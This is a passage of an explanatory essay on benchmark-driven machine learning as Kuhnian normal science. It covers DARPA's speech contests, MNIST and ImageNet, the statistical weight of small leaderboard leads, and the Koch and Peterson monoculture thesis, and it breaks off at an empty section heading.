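# Benchmark-driven machine learning as Kuhnian normal science, and what AI safety research takes from it

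## What is normal science, and what is a machine-learning benchmark?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program, called a model, to a large number of examples instead of writing out the rules for a task. Since the late 1980s, researchers have increasingly judged new methods by benchmarks. A benchmark combines a task, a dataset and a metric so that people can score different models under the same conditions and rank them. A new method usually gains acceptance by beating the best score so far. Some historians and philosophers liken this to "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's name for research that solves puzzles inside a framework the community accepts and does not question. In *State-of-the-Art*, a short commentary on the culture of benchmarking, Campolo (2025) writes that researchers who accept a benchmark take up a kind of puzzle-solving in Kuhn's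 sense, though its form and effects still need closer study. AI safety research has adopted much of this method, so the comparison is relevant to it too.

### Kuhn's account of science

Kuhn, who trained as a physicist before turning to the history and philosophy of science, traces the central idea of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) to a year he spent among social scientists at the end of the 1950s. He was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate, since physicists and chemists seldom did. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, but they shared achievements that, for a time, "provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". He called these achievements paradigms.

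A paradigm, in the sense that matters for machine learning, is an accepted scientific achievement together with the methods and standards that scientists draw from it. A research community uses it to decide what to work on and what counts as a solution. Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry are examples. Such an achievement is striking enough to draw a lasting following away from its rivals, and unfinished enough to leave the followers plenty to do. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and one reader, Margaret Masterman, counted at least twenty-two senses.

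The study of electricity shows what changes when a field acquires a paradigm. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Each school built its theory around the effects it explained best and left the others for later. Benjamin Franklin's theory won over most experimenters, largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. It could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn observes that a paradigm has to look better than its competitors, but that none has ever explained every fact it could be tested against. After Franklin, electricians stopped rebuilding their subject from first principles in every book. They designed special equipment, studied a few chosen effects in detail and wrote short articles for one another.

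Normal science is this later, settled research. Kuhn called it "mopping-up operations" and thought that most scientists spend their whole careers on it. Some of the work measures more exactly the quantities that matter under the paradigm. Some of it brings theory and observation into closer agreement. George Atwood's machine, for example, gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after the *Principia*. Other work fills gaps in the theory, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s when he determined the strength of gravitational attraction, which Newton had not needed to know. None of these people was looking for a new kind of phenomenon. They knew roughly what they would find, and the difficulty was in working out how to obtain the result.

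That is why Kuhn speaks of puzzles. A puzzle, in his sense, has an assured solution. A random selection of pieces from two jigsaw boxes is hard to assemble, but it is not a puzzle, because it probably has no solution and so cannot test anyone's skill. Kuhn says that pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles for the same reason. A puzzle also has rules about what counts as solving it. A child can make an attractive picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table, but solving the jigsaw requires using every piece, plain side down, and leaving no holes.

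When a researcher fails to solve a puzzle in normal science, colleagues fault the researcher rather than the theory. Kuhn quotes the proverb that it is a poor carpenter who blames his tools. Throughout the first half of the eighteenth century, mathematicians tried and failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. A few proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, but their colleagues did not take the proposal very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that Newton's law could stand. Researchers doing normal science do not test the framework, because the puzzle exists only for someone who already takes the framework for granted.

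Kuhn acknowledged that normal science has "drastically restricted vision" and that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that nobody can put in the form of a puzzle. He thought the restriction was worth having because it pushes scientists to study a small part of nature in a depth they would never otherwise attempt. It also makes surprises visible, since only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong.

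An anomaly is a result that the accepted framework did not lead researchers to expect and cannot easily absorb. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was carrying out a routine study of cathode rays when he saw a screen glow that should have stayed dark. Seven more weeks of work led to the discovery of X-rays. At least one other physicist had seen the same glow without discovering anything. Kuhn compares such cases with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second, including a few impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At first nearly everyone identified the false cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. With longer exposures people grew uneasy, and most then saw what was wrong, though some never did.

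Kuhn held that a single anomaly rarely overturns a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* contrasts this view with that of Karl Popper, for whom one reproducible counterexample is enough to reject a theory. On Kuhn's account, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can, and this often turns out well, as it did with the moon's motion. Astronomers knew for a long time that Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted, but no one seriously doubted the theory for that reason.

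Practitioners lose confidence in their framework when anomalies accumulate or cast doubt on something the field cannot work without. Kuhn calls this loss of confidence a crisis. His best-known example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre. Astronomers could remove any one discrepancy by adjusting the system's circles, but a correction in one place tended to produce an error in another, and the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. By the early sixteenth century, many of Europe's best astronomers recognised that the system was failing to solve its own traditional problems. During a crisis, rival versions of the old framework multiply, and practitioners no longer agree about what the framework is.

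A crisis may end without a revolution, because someone solves the problem by ordinary means or because the field leaves it for a later generation with better tools. It may also end in a revolution, in which the community adopts a new paradigm and revises some of its basic beliefs, methods and standards. No neutral rule decides between the competing paradigms, since each side judges partly by the standards of its own. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn qualified this account slightly, writing that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not strictly required.

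### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can prove, divides a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. This arrangement took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began running its speech-recognition programme on shared data and scores.

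MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all these parts on a small scale. The learning problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The most common version has 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. The metric is the percentage of test images that a model labels correctly or, equivalently, the percentage it gets wrong. For several years Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reproduces the list as it stood in February 1999. A linear classifier, one of the simplest methods listed, got 12.0 per cent of the test digits wrong. Comparing each new digit with the most similar stored ones reduced the error to 5.0 per cent. The best entry, a combination of small neural networks called boosted LeNet-4,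 had an error of 0.7 per cent.

The top score on such a list is called the state of the art, or SOTA. The phrase dates from the eighteenth century, when writers on subjects such as navigation often said "the present state of the art". Campolo points out that the term still refers to the present in machine learning, where it marks the best score today and not the distance to some final goal. On MNIST, current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. They then move to harder benchmarks, which often combine several tasks. GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, covers nine tasks and reports the unweighted average of their scores.

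The score is useful because the training and test data are separate. A program could store all 60,000 training images with their labels and pick a digit at random for any image it had not stored. It would score 100 per cent on the training images, but only about 10 per cent on new handwriting. If engineers tested a model on the examples they used to build it, it might likewise score well by memorizing them. They therefore keep a held-out test set, which they don't use in training, to measure how the model does on examples it has not seen.

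In symbols, let f be the model, let xᵢ be a test image and yᵢ its correct label, and let ℓ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Over n test images the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is simply the share of wrong answers. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the images that the same source could ever supply. Nobody can compute that number directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together suffice for the empirical error to stand in for it: the test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of each will sometimes do, at the price of a less certain estimate.

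The original data used to build MNIST did not meet the requirement of a single distribution. Its training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and its test digits from five hundred high-school students. A poor score on that split could have reflected a poor method or just a difference in handwriting between the two groups. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups' digits before dividing them again into training and test sets. An MNIST score now estimates how well a model does on that particular mixture of writers. Claims about other people's handwriting, or about the field's progress in recognising images in general, need further evidence.

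Independence is harder to enforce, because it depends on how people behave. One textbook tells researchers to lock the test set in a "vault" until the work is finished. Campolo doubts that many take this advice seriously, because a quick, unambiguous score strongly tempts them to test again. Netflix used secret data instead of relying on self-restraint when it ran the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest from 2006 to 2009 to predict how subscribers would rate films. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner, so a team gained nothing in the final ranking from tuning its entries to the leaderboard.

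### How much a small lead is worth

Even an untouched test set gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy, because it is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A labels 912 correctly and model B 905, so their accuracies are 91.2 and 90.5 per cent. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n independently drawn images has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For A this is √(0.912 × 0.088/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, and for B it is almost the same. Two standard errors either side of each score give ranges of 89.4 to 93.0 for A and 88.6 to 92.4 for B, which mostly overlap.

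A's lead is 0.7 points. If the two models make their mistakes independently of each other, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), about 1.3 points, so the lead is roughly half its standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. The organisers would need between 13,000 and 14,000 images to make a lead of 0.7 points twice its standard error.

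This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because models tested on the same images tend to get the same hard ones wrong. The comparison therefore depends on the images that only one model gets right. Suppose A alone is right on 27 images and B alone on 20. If neither model is really better, each of those 47 images is like the toss of a fair coin, and 47 tosses split at least that unevenly nearly four times in ten. The ranking would be fairly safe if B had failed on every image that A failed on and on seven more, because seven tosses all land the same way only about once in 64 tries. A results table shows only the scores, with 91.2 in bold and 90.5 in ordinary type, so readers can't tell these two cases apart, and A is considered the state of the art in both.

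The same arithmetic applies to the MNIST leaderboard of 1999. Boosted LeNet-4 had 0.7 per cent errors and the next entries had 0.8, a difference of about ten digits in 10,000, and each of those scores has a standard error of a little under 0.1 points. The order at the top was therefore close to a guess. The drop from the linear classifier's 12.0 per cent to 0.8 was another matter, at more than thirty standard errors. A leaderboard can be excellent evidence that one family of methods beats another and still be poor evidence about who came first. (All of this supposes that nobody used the test images to choose between versions of a model, and repeated use of one test set raises a separate worry.)

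Empirical AI safety researchers measure harmful behaviour in real models, such as deceiving users or helping with dangerous requests, and try to reduce it. They disagree about which problems matter most and what would show that a model is safe, much as researchers before Franklin disagreed about electricity. Some therefore ask whether their field has a paradigm yet. If Kuhn is right, a paradigm would give them problems they could count on solving, but would also make it easier to overlook dangers that do not fit the paradigm.

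## How did benchmarks come to organise machine learning?

For its first thirty years, artificial intelligence had several schools, each with its own idea of the subject, and no test that all of them accepted, much like the study of electricity before Franklin. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) calls the field of that period a protoscience because rival projects developed side by side under charismatic leaders who had no common theory or method for settling their disputes. Benchmarks supplied such a method in the late 1980s. The paper argues that they also helped narrow the field to a single approach a generation later.

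### Rival schools and toy problems

Historians usually date AI from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Several attendees went on to dominate the field for decades, but they had different plans for it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that imitated the shortcuts people take when they solve problems. John McCarthy favoured formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to arise from many small, specialised modules working together. All of them practised what was later called symbolic AI, in which the programmer writes down concepts and rules and the machine manipulates them. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt worked instead on neural networks, webs of simple artificial neurons that adjust to examples. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest such networks could not solve certain easy problems, and interest in neural networks faded for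 years.

These researchers disagreed even about what would make a theory good. Some wanted it to resemble the brain, others wanted it to resemble human thought, and McCarthy wanted it to be mathematically rigorous. He later admitted that the groups had become "separate empires" that talked to each other too little.

Since they could not settle the matter by argument, they demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks or solving simplified chess positions. Success on these problems was poor evidence that the programs would work on larger ones. A chess player has roughly thirty legal moves in a typical position, so a program has to consider about 900 sequences to look two moves ahead and about 729 million to look six moves ahead. Simon nevertheless predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

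DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for much of this work and asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its computing programme from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 2.2 million dollars, and for the next three decades it sent two or three million a year to a few elite groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to a history of DARPA's computing work that Koch and Peterson quote, programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess what they were funding, and grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another. During talks, managers therefore watched for nervousness in the speaker and boredom in the other grantees.

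In 1984 McCarthy asked for better standards in his presidential address to the field's main association. By then companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules specialists supplied by hand. These systems worked on narrow tasks, such as sorting loan applications, but failed badly on broader ones, such as medical diagnosis. Investors and funders withdrew in the late 1980s, in one of the slumps researchers call AI winters.

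### An early shared dataset

Researchers working on handwriting recognition had already discovered how useful a common test could be. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs asked fifty people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards, and Highleyman offered to send a copy to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis already contained many of the ideas behind later benchmarks.

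The shared cards exposed a large discrepancy. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and his colleague tried it on their own data, it recognised 19.6 per cent. Bledsoe later trained the method on the writing of forty of the fifty people and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first recorded use of a held-out test set. Highleyman thought the dataset was "unintended, incomplete" as a standard and hoped for something better planned. Sharing the data remained an informal arrangement among people working on one problem, and shared tests became the rule only after a funder demanded them.

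### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

Speech recognition was in particular trouble with its funders. John Pierce, a respected research executive at Bell Labs, had written a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966. In 1969 he sent the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* a much harsher letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote that the field attracted people with money in the same way as "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He said its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems and spending heavily without anyone gaining "simple, clear, sure knowledge". According to Koch and Peterson, the criticism largely ended American funding for research on computers and language until 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

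In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed funding the subject again through a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings new to their systems, and the team with the most words right would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods so that the others could learn from the outcome. This answered Pierce's complaint, because a funder could compare this year's score with last year's without trusting the researchers' own account. Campolo sees the same pattern that the historian Theodore Porter found among American army engineers, who took up cost-benefit analysis only when politicians and rival agencies challenged their judgement.

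According to Koch and Peterson, Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Its two entrants took opposite approaches to speech recognition. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon relied on written rules. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, describes part of the group's system. The system converted the sound into possible speech sounds and matched them against a pronunciation dictionary, which the group had expanded with more than 150 rules about how speakers alter sounds. One rule allowed "Columbia" to have three or four syllables. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of unobserved states that each produce various sounds with various probabilities. A computer estimates the probabilities from recordings. With enough recordings of "Columbia",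 the computer can estimate how often people drop the syllable without anyone having to write a rule about it.

The workshop proceedings also contain test procedures by David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the agency that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each laboratory was to run its system on 100 recorded sentences, once with a grammar that restricted which words could follow which and once without. Three visitors would also read thirty sentences each aloud. (The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five of these in half an hour, and the visitors had to record the rest for later.)

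Pallett forbade the teams to improve their systems by repeated runs on the test material, but he let them reuse it to compare grammars or algorithms. He recognised that enough reuse would amount to "training on test material". Both laboratories also had the complete list of sentences from which he drew the test, and in some cases they had fitted their grammars to it. The test set's independence was therefore in some doubt from the beginning.

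BBN's statistical model beat the rule-based system in 1987, but by a small margin that could easily have been luck on a test of about that size. The following year five more teams took part, and the statistical model's decisive win was much better evidence. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Counting correct words was a crude measure, since a system lost no more for mishearing "not" than for mishearing "the", but it let researchers rank two approaches they had been unable to rank by argument.

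The workshop proceedings suggest that several people contributed to the common task framework, although histories tend to give Wayne most of the credit. Orr and Kang, for example, say he introduced it in 1986. The proceedings list Sears, not Wayne, as the programme manager in March 1987, and Pallett traces his procedures back through visits to laboratories in 1986 to a draft of December 1985.

Sources also disagree about when the framework began. Campolo dates its conventions to the 1970s, while Freiesleben and Zezulka date DARPA's adoption of it to the late 1980s. The dates may differ partly because they refer to different events, since researchers can share data and scores for years before a funder requires it. For the field as a whole, the later date fits Church's testimony better. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that evaluation "was not a thing" when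 Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

Researchers did not welcome the official tests, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again". Yet many of those who objected were soon testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA money. Campolo reports that the linguist Mark Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. Testing showed researchers immediately and unambiguously whether their latest change had helped, which peer review could not do, and it gave funders a chart of progress over the years.

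### From speech to every other problem

The method soon moved beyond speech. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual workshop on searching documents, with common tasks and data. Researchers at Bell Labs turned handwriting samples from NIST into MNIST, which Koch and Peterson date to 1993, five years before the publication that people usually cite. Scientific conferences began to hold competitions without government involvement, and companies began to sponsor them. The Netflix Prize drew more than 50,000 people from 186 countries, but Netflix never used the winning system because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Over the same years, papers came to need a state-of-the-art score to be published at the main machine-learning venues, though such a score did not guarantee publication.

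For about two decades, however, researchers kept working on several kinds of model even though they had benchmarks to compare them. Some worked on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, and others on Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. In the mid-1990s many turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin and have attractive mathematical guarantees. Neural networks had also returned after researchers worked out in the 1980s how to train networks with several layers. Because data and computing power were scarce, these models reached similar accuracy, and no leaderboard gave researchers a strong reason to settle on one.

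Researchers also had other reasons to prefer a method. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers with theoretical and psychological analysis as well as experiments. Many papers plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so readers could see whether a method learned from little data. One influential theory of the 1980s required learning methods to use both data and computing time efficiently, and another linked simplicity to good performance on new cases.

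### AlexNet

This balance ended with a competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled with the objects in them. At the time it held about 1.3 million images, far more than any earlier academic dataset. Its creators could afford so many labels because they hired many people, often for less than the minimum wage, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's.

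AlexNet's design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, and differed mostly in size. Koch and Peterson give LeCun's network three hidden layers (the layers of artificial neurons between input and output) and about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its creators could train it because they used graphics processors, which were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once. Andrew Ng and his students had already shown that these chips greatly speed up the training of neural networks. In 2022, the researcher Andrej Karpathy compared both networks with the systems of that time and concluded that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

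The result therefore gave researchers little new theory, but it showed that a larger network with more data could beat every rival on a test the whole field took seriously. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, took over in the following years, and researchers found that they could usually raise their scores again by making the network and the dataset even larger.

### The evidence for a monoculture

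Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced formal evaluation at DARPA and NIST, inventors of important algorithms, and researchers at companies such as Google and Microsoft. They also examined 90,000 papers from 14 leading research venues between 1993 and 2018. Using keywords for five approaches to AI, they estimated how often new papers on each appeared, how uncertain that estimate was, and when the rate changed. Papers on neural networks increased abruptly from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

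A level rate means that people kept working on the alternatives, though these made up a smaller share of a growing field. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on support vector machines. If it grows to 5,000 papers a year and still publishes 100 on support vector machines, their share falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, although nobody has given them up. Koch and Peterson likewise treat constant output in a fast-growing field as a decline in relevance. Newcomers seem to have gone almost entirely to deep learning.

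The count relies on a keyword search, which can miss a method that has become so ordinary that authors no longer mention it in a title or abstract. It may also miss people who kept working on older methods but published in statistics journals instead. Neither gap is likely to explain such an abrupt rise in one approach. The count is harder to interpret, because it would look much the same whether the field had neglected promising alternatives or had sensibly settled on the best method available.

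Koch and Peterson's explanation is based on career incentives. If reviewers judge a contribution mainly by whether it beats the state of the art, the safest way to get a paper accepted is to improve the current best model slightly. Suppose the best model on a benchmark gets 80 per cent of cases right. A doctoral student who adjusts that model may reach 80.5 within a few months and have something to publish. Another student who develops a different kind of model may need years to bring it from 60 per cent to 79, and it will still score below the leader. Each student who makes the cautious choice also improves the leading approach a little, making it harder for the next student to compete with a different one.

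This incentive existed in the 1990s too, when several kinds of model flourished. It seems to produce a monoculture only when one approach is well ahead and researchers can keep improving it by a known method. After 2012 deep learning met both conditions. An unnamed scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because the gains might shrink but were guaranteed, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

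### Chips, data and company money

Hardware and data also favoured deep learning. Graphics processors helped neural networks much more than they helped rival methods, which also gained less from very large datasets. Anyone who wanted accurate predictions after 2012 therefore had a good reason to choose deep learning, even without a leaderboard.

Companies had the data and the money to build on this advantage. Google set up a deep-learning laboratory in 2011 and bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory. By 2022 the US government was spending more than 6 billion dollars a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion. Some of Koch and Peterson's interviewees at large companies thought that this money had led the field to focus on making models bigger, because a firm can plan around steady gains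 more easily than around open-ended research.

Control over the datasets was concentrated as well. One of the researchers behind a study of some 400 institutions that create datasets told AIhub, a website about AI research, that about twelve of them accounted for at least half of all dataset use. These few institutions have a large say in which problems the field works on.

Koch and Peterson include chips, data and company money in their own account, so the dispute is over how much benchmarks mattered. Isolating the effect of benchmarks would require comparing fields that had the same hardware and funding but judged research differently. Koch and Peterson follow one field, in which fast chips, large datasets and corporate laboratories all arrived within a few years of each other. Their history makes a good case that benchmarks sped up the change, since a public contest showed everyone at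 once which method was ahead. It is weaker evidence that the field would have stayed diverse without benchmarks. Deep learning served the companies' products so well that they would probably have invested in it anyway.

A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a symbiosis in which each strengthened the other. On this view, researchers who compete on benchmarks need accuracy, which large neural networks provide better than any other method. These networks are also so opaque that reviewers and theorists have trouble judging them except by their benchmark scores, which makes the field more dependent on benchmarks.

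The earlier paper offers some support for the half of the argument that concerns opacity. The theory that tied good predictions to simplicity could not explain why enormous networks predict so well, and researchers have no guarantee that training will find the best solution. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because practitioners could get results they did not understand. The speech angered LeCun, though he did not claim that a theory explaining those results existed. He replied that keeping to methods one can analyse when others work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is good there. If he is right, the narrowing of the field was a reasonable response to evidence. Koch and Peterson decline to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse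 than a more varied science.

Koch and Peterson's publication data stop in 2018, only a year after Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. For 2019 to 2021, the last years their history covers, they rely on interviews and documents. Their counts also treat all neural networks as one approach, so they don't measure how much variety remained among researchers who used deep learning. Koch and Peterson say that researchers tried new designs between 2012 and 2017, but that after the transformer such work almost stopped until 2021. Writing in 2024, they thought the way the field judged models might be changing again. A popular new kind of leaderboard ranked chatbots by the votes of users, who asked any question they liked and picked the better of two answers.

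## Does benchmark-driven machine learning fit Kuhn's description?

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the comparison with Kuhn in *Position*, a paper about what researchers overlook when they rely on benchmarks. They call benchmarks, leaderboards and standard software "normal science with the friction removed". Someone who wants to improve on the best current model can download the data, the scoring program and the settings that others have spent years tuning, while someone with an unfamiliar kind of model has to rebuild most of this before anyone can compare the two. A scoring program can evaluate a result in minutes, whereas Kuhn's physicists, who also shared problems and instruments, sometimes needed years to establish whether a colleague had solved a problem.

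If Lotfi and colleagues are right, machine learning should have the features Kuhn used to identify normal science. Its researchers would work from a shared achievement, on problems they know can be solved, under rules about what counts as a solution. They would blame failures on the researcher and set surprising results aside for as long as they could.

### Achievements and assured solutions

AlexNet's 2012 win on ImageNet gave deep learning an achievement of the kind Kuhn meant. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, compare his paradigms with "model-types", such as neural networks or support vector machines. Researchers committed to a model-type take its success on one problem as a sign that, with more work, it will succeed on many others. AlexNet raised this expectation for neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, one of its creators, later said it had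 seemed clear that anyone who did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. Researchers went on to try neural networks on causal and logical reasoning, where other methods were often better, much as Newton's successors spent decades extending his laws to new problems.

Such an achievement is harder to find in the quarter-century before AlexNet. Speech researchers had the statistical models that won DARPA's contests, but the wider field had several competing methods and shared only a way of testing them. A year before AlexNet, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) still classed artificial intelligence as a "pre-paradigm" field. Burfoot thought its researchers had no rigorous way to produce theories, test them and discard the failures, although they had been competing on benchmarks for more than twenty years.

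Kuhn's puzzles also have an assured solution. People can recognise the objects in photographs, so researchers working on ImageNet knew that the task was possible. Other benchmarks lack this assurance. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams used survey data to predict how children's lives had turned out by age 15. All the models did poorly, which, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, led researchers to ask whether anyone could predict such outcomes. Alternatively, the survey may have covered too few families or left out the facts that mattered. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, so the task was not a puzzle in Kuhn's sense.

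Unlike a jigsaw, even a feasible benchmark has no last piece that completes it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that a perfect score may be out of reach because some test labels are wrong. Researchers can still usually count on another small improvement. After 2012, that assurance came from deep learning rather than from the benchmark, because larger networks and datasets kept raising the scores.

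### Rules, blame and surprises

Kuhn thought a puzzle needed rules about both the solution and the steps towards it. The eighteenth-century mathematicians who struggled with the moon's motion had to derive it from Newton's laws, so they could not simply fit a formula to the observations. Machine learning normally proceeds by fitting a formula to observations. Entrants in benchmark contests must keep the test data out of training, and some contests add other restrictions, but otherwise they may use almost any method. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an "iron rule" for progress in the field from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt: "Whatever works, judged by benchmark results."

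Researchers partly keep the habit of blaming the solver. Dotan and Milli observe that when a neural network does badly, people committed to neural networks adjust its settings or argue that it needed more data or computing power. They compare this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists protect the core of a theory by revising the assumptions around it, such as those about an instrument's accuracy.

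In Kuhn's account, failure to solve a puzzle reflects on the scientist because everyone uses the same framework. In a contest between different kinds of model, failure can also reflect on the framework. Koch and Peterson treat the speech results of 1988 as a defeat for hand-written rules in general, not just for the team that wrote them. The speech teams all took the test for granted but used different frameworks, and the contest helped funders and researchers decide between them.

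Machine learning fits Kuhn's description least well in how it handles anomalies. An anomaly has to violate a definite expectation, as Röntgen's glowing screen did. For most of its history, machine learning had no theory that predicted what a new model should score, so a low score was only an unsolved puzzle. Researchers did have one large anomaly, because the accepted link between simplicity and good prediction could not explain why enormous networks worked. They carried on without an explanation, as Kuhn would have expected, but the problem never grew into a crisis, because they could keep improving scores without solving it.

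Scaling laws, which Campolo mentions as part of benchmark culture, come closer to giving researchers an expected result. These formulas estimate a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A large model that fell far short of the estimate would be an anomaly in something like Kuhn's sense.

### Small gains and large jumps on ImageNet

Koch and Peterson also apply Kuhn's distinction to the history of a leaderboard, calling small gains in the best score normal science and treating large leaps as signs of major innovations. The ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, is a good test case because it includes the most famous leap.

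Entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had only one official label, although a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The organisers explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they therefore let a model offer five labels and counted it wrong only if none matched the official one. The table shows the winning error rates in six of the eight contests. The 2011 figure comes from Dotan and Milli, and the others come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error on the same task at about 5 per cent.

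| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Fall since the row above (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 9.7 (two years) | 59% (two years) |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

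In percentage points, the figures support Koch and Peterson. AlexNet lowered the error by 9.4 points in one year, against 2.4 the year before. The next 9.7 points took two years, and later gains were smaller still. (The organisers changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2012, so the early steps are not an exact comparison.)

Measured by the shares in the last column, however, the error began to fall quickly in 2012 and on average kept falling at least as fast until 2015. AlexNet removed 36 per cent of the remaining errors. The fall of 59 per cent between 2012 and 2014 also works out at about 36 per cent a year, because 0.64 × 0.64 is roughly 0.41. ResNet then removed 47 per cent in a single year. The pace dropped to about 21 per cent a year between 2015 and 2017. There is a good case for using shares, because once the error has reached 6.7 per cent, it can fall by fewer than seven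 more points.

Neither scale separates the innovations that changed the field from those that did not. ResNet cut the error by almost half, but it was a deeper neural network in a contest that neural networks already dominated, so it was excellent normal science. AlexNet changed the field with a design more than twenty years old. BBN's statistical model won the first speech contest in 1987 by a small margin, although its approach soon replaced written rules.

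A wider survey gives further reason for caution. Ott and colleagues collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, and sorted by shape the 1,079 score histories long enough to analyse. About 43 per cent rose steadily, 35 per cent levelled off early and 22 per cent stayed almost flat before a sudden burst. Some bursts probably mark breakthroughs, but a flat stretch can also mean few people were working on the benchmark. Their example of steady growth is ImageNet, perhaps because their data show steady work on image classification only from 2013, after AlexNet.

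### A shared test without a shared theory

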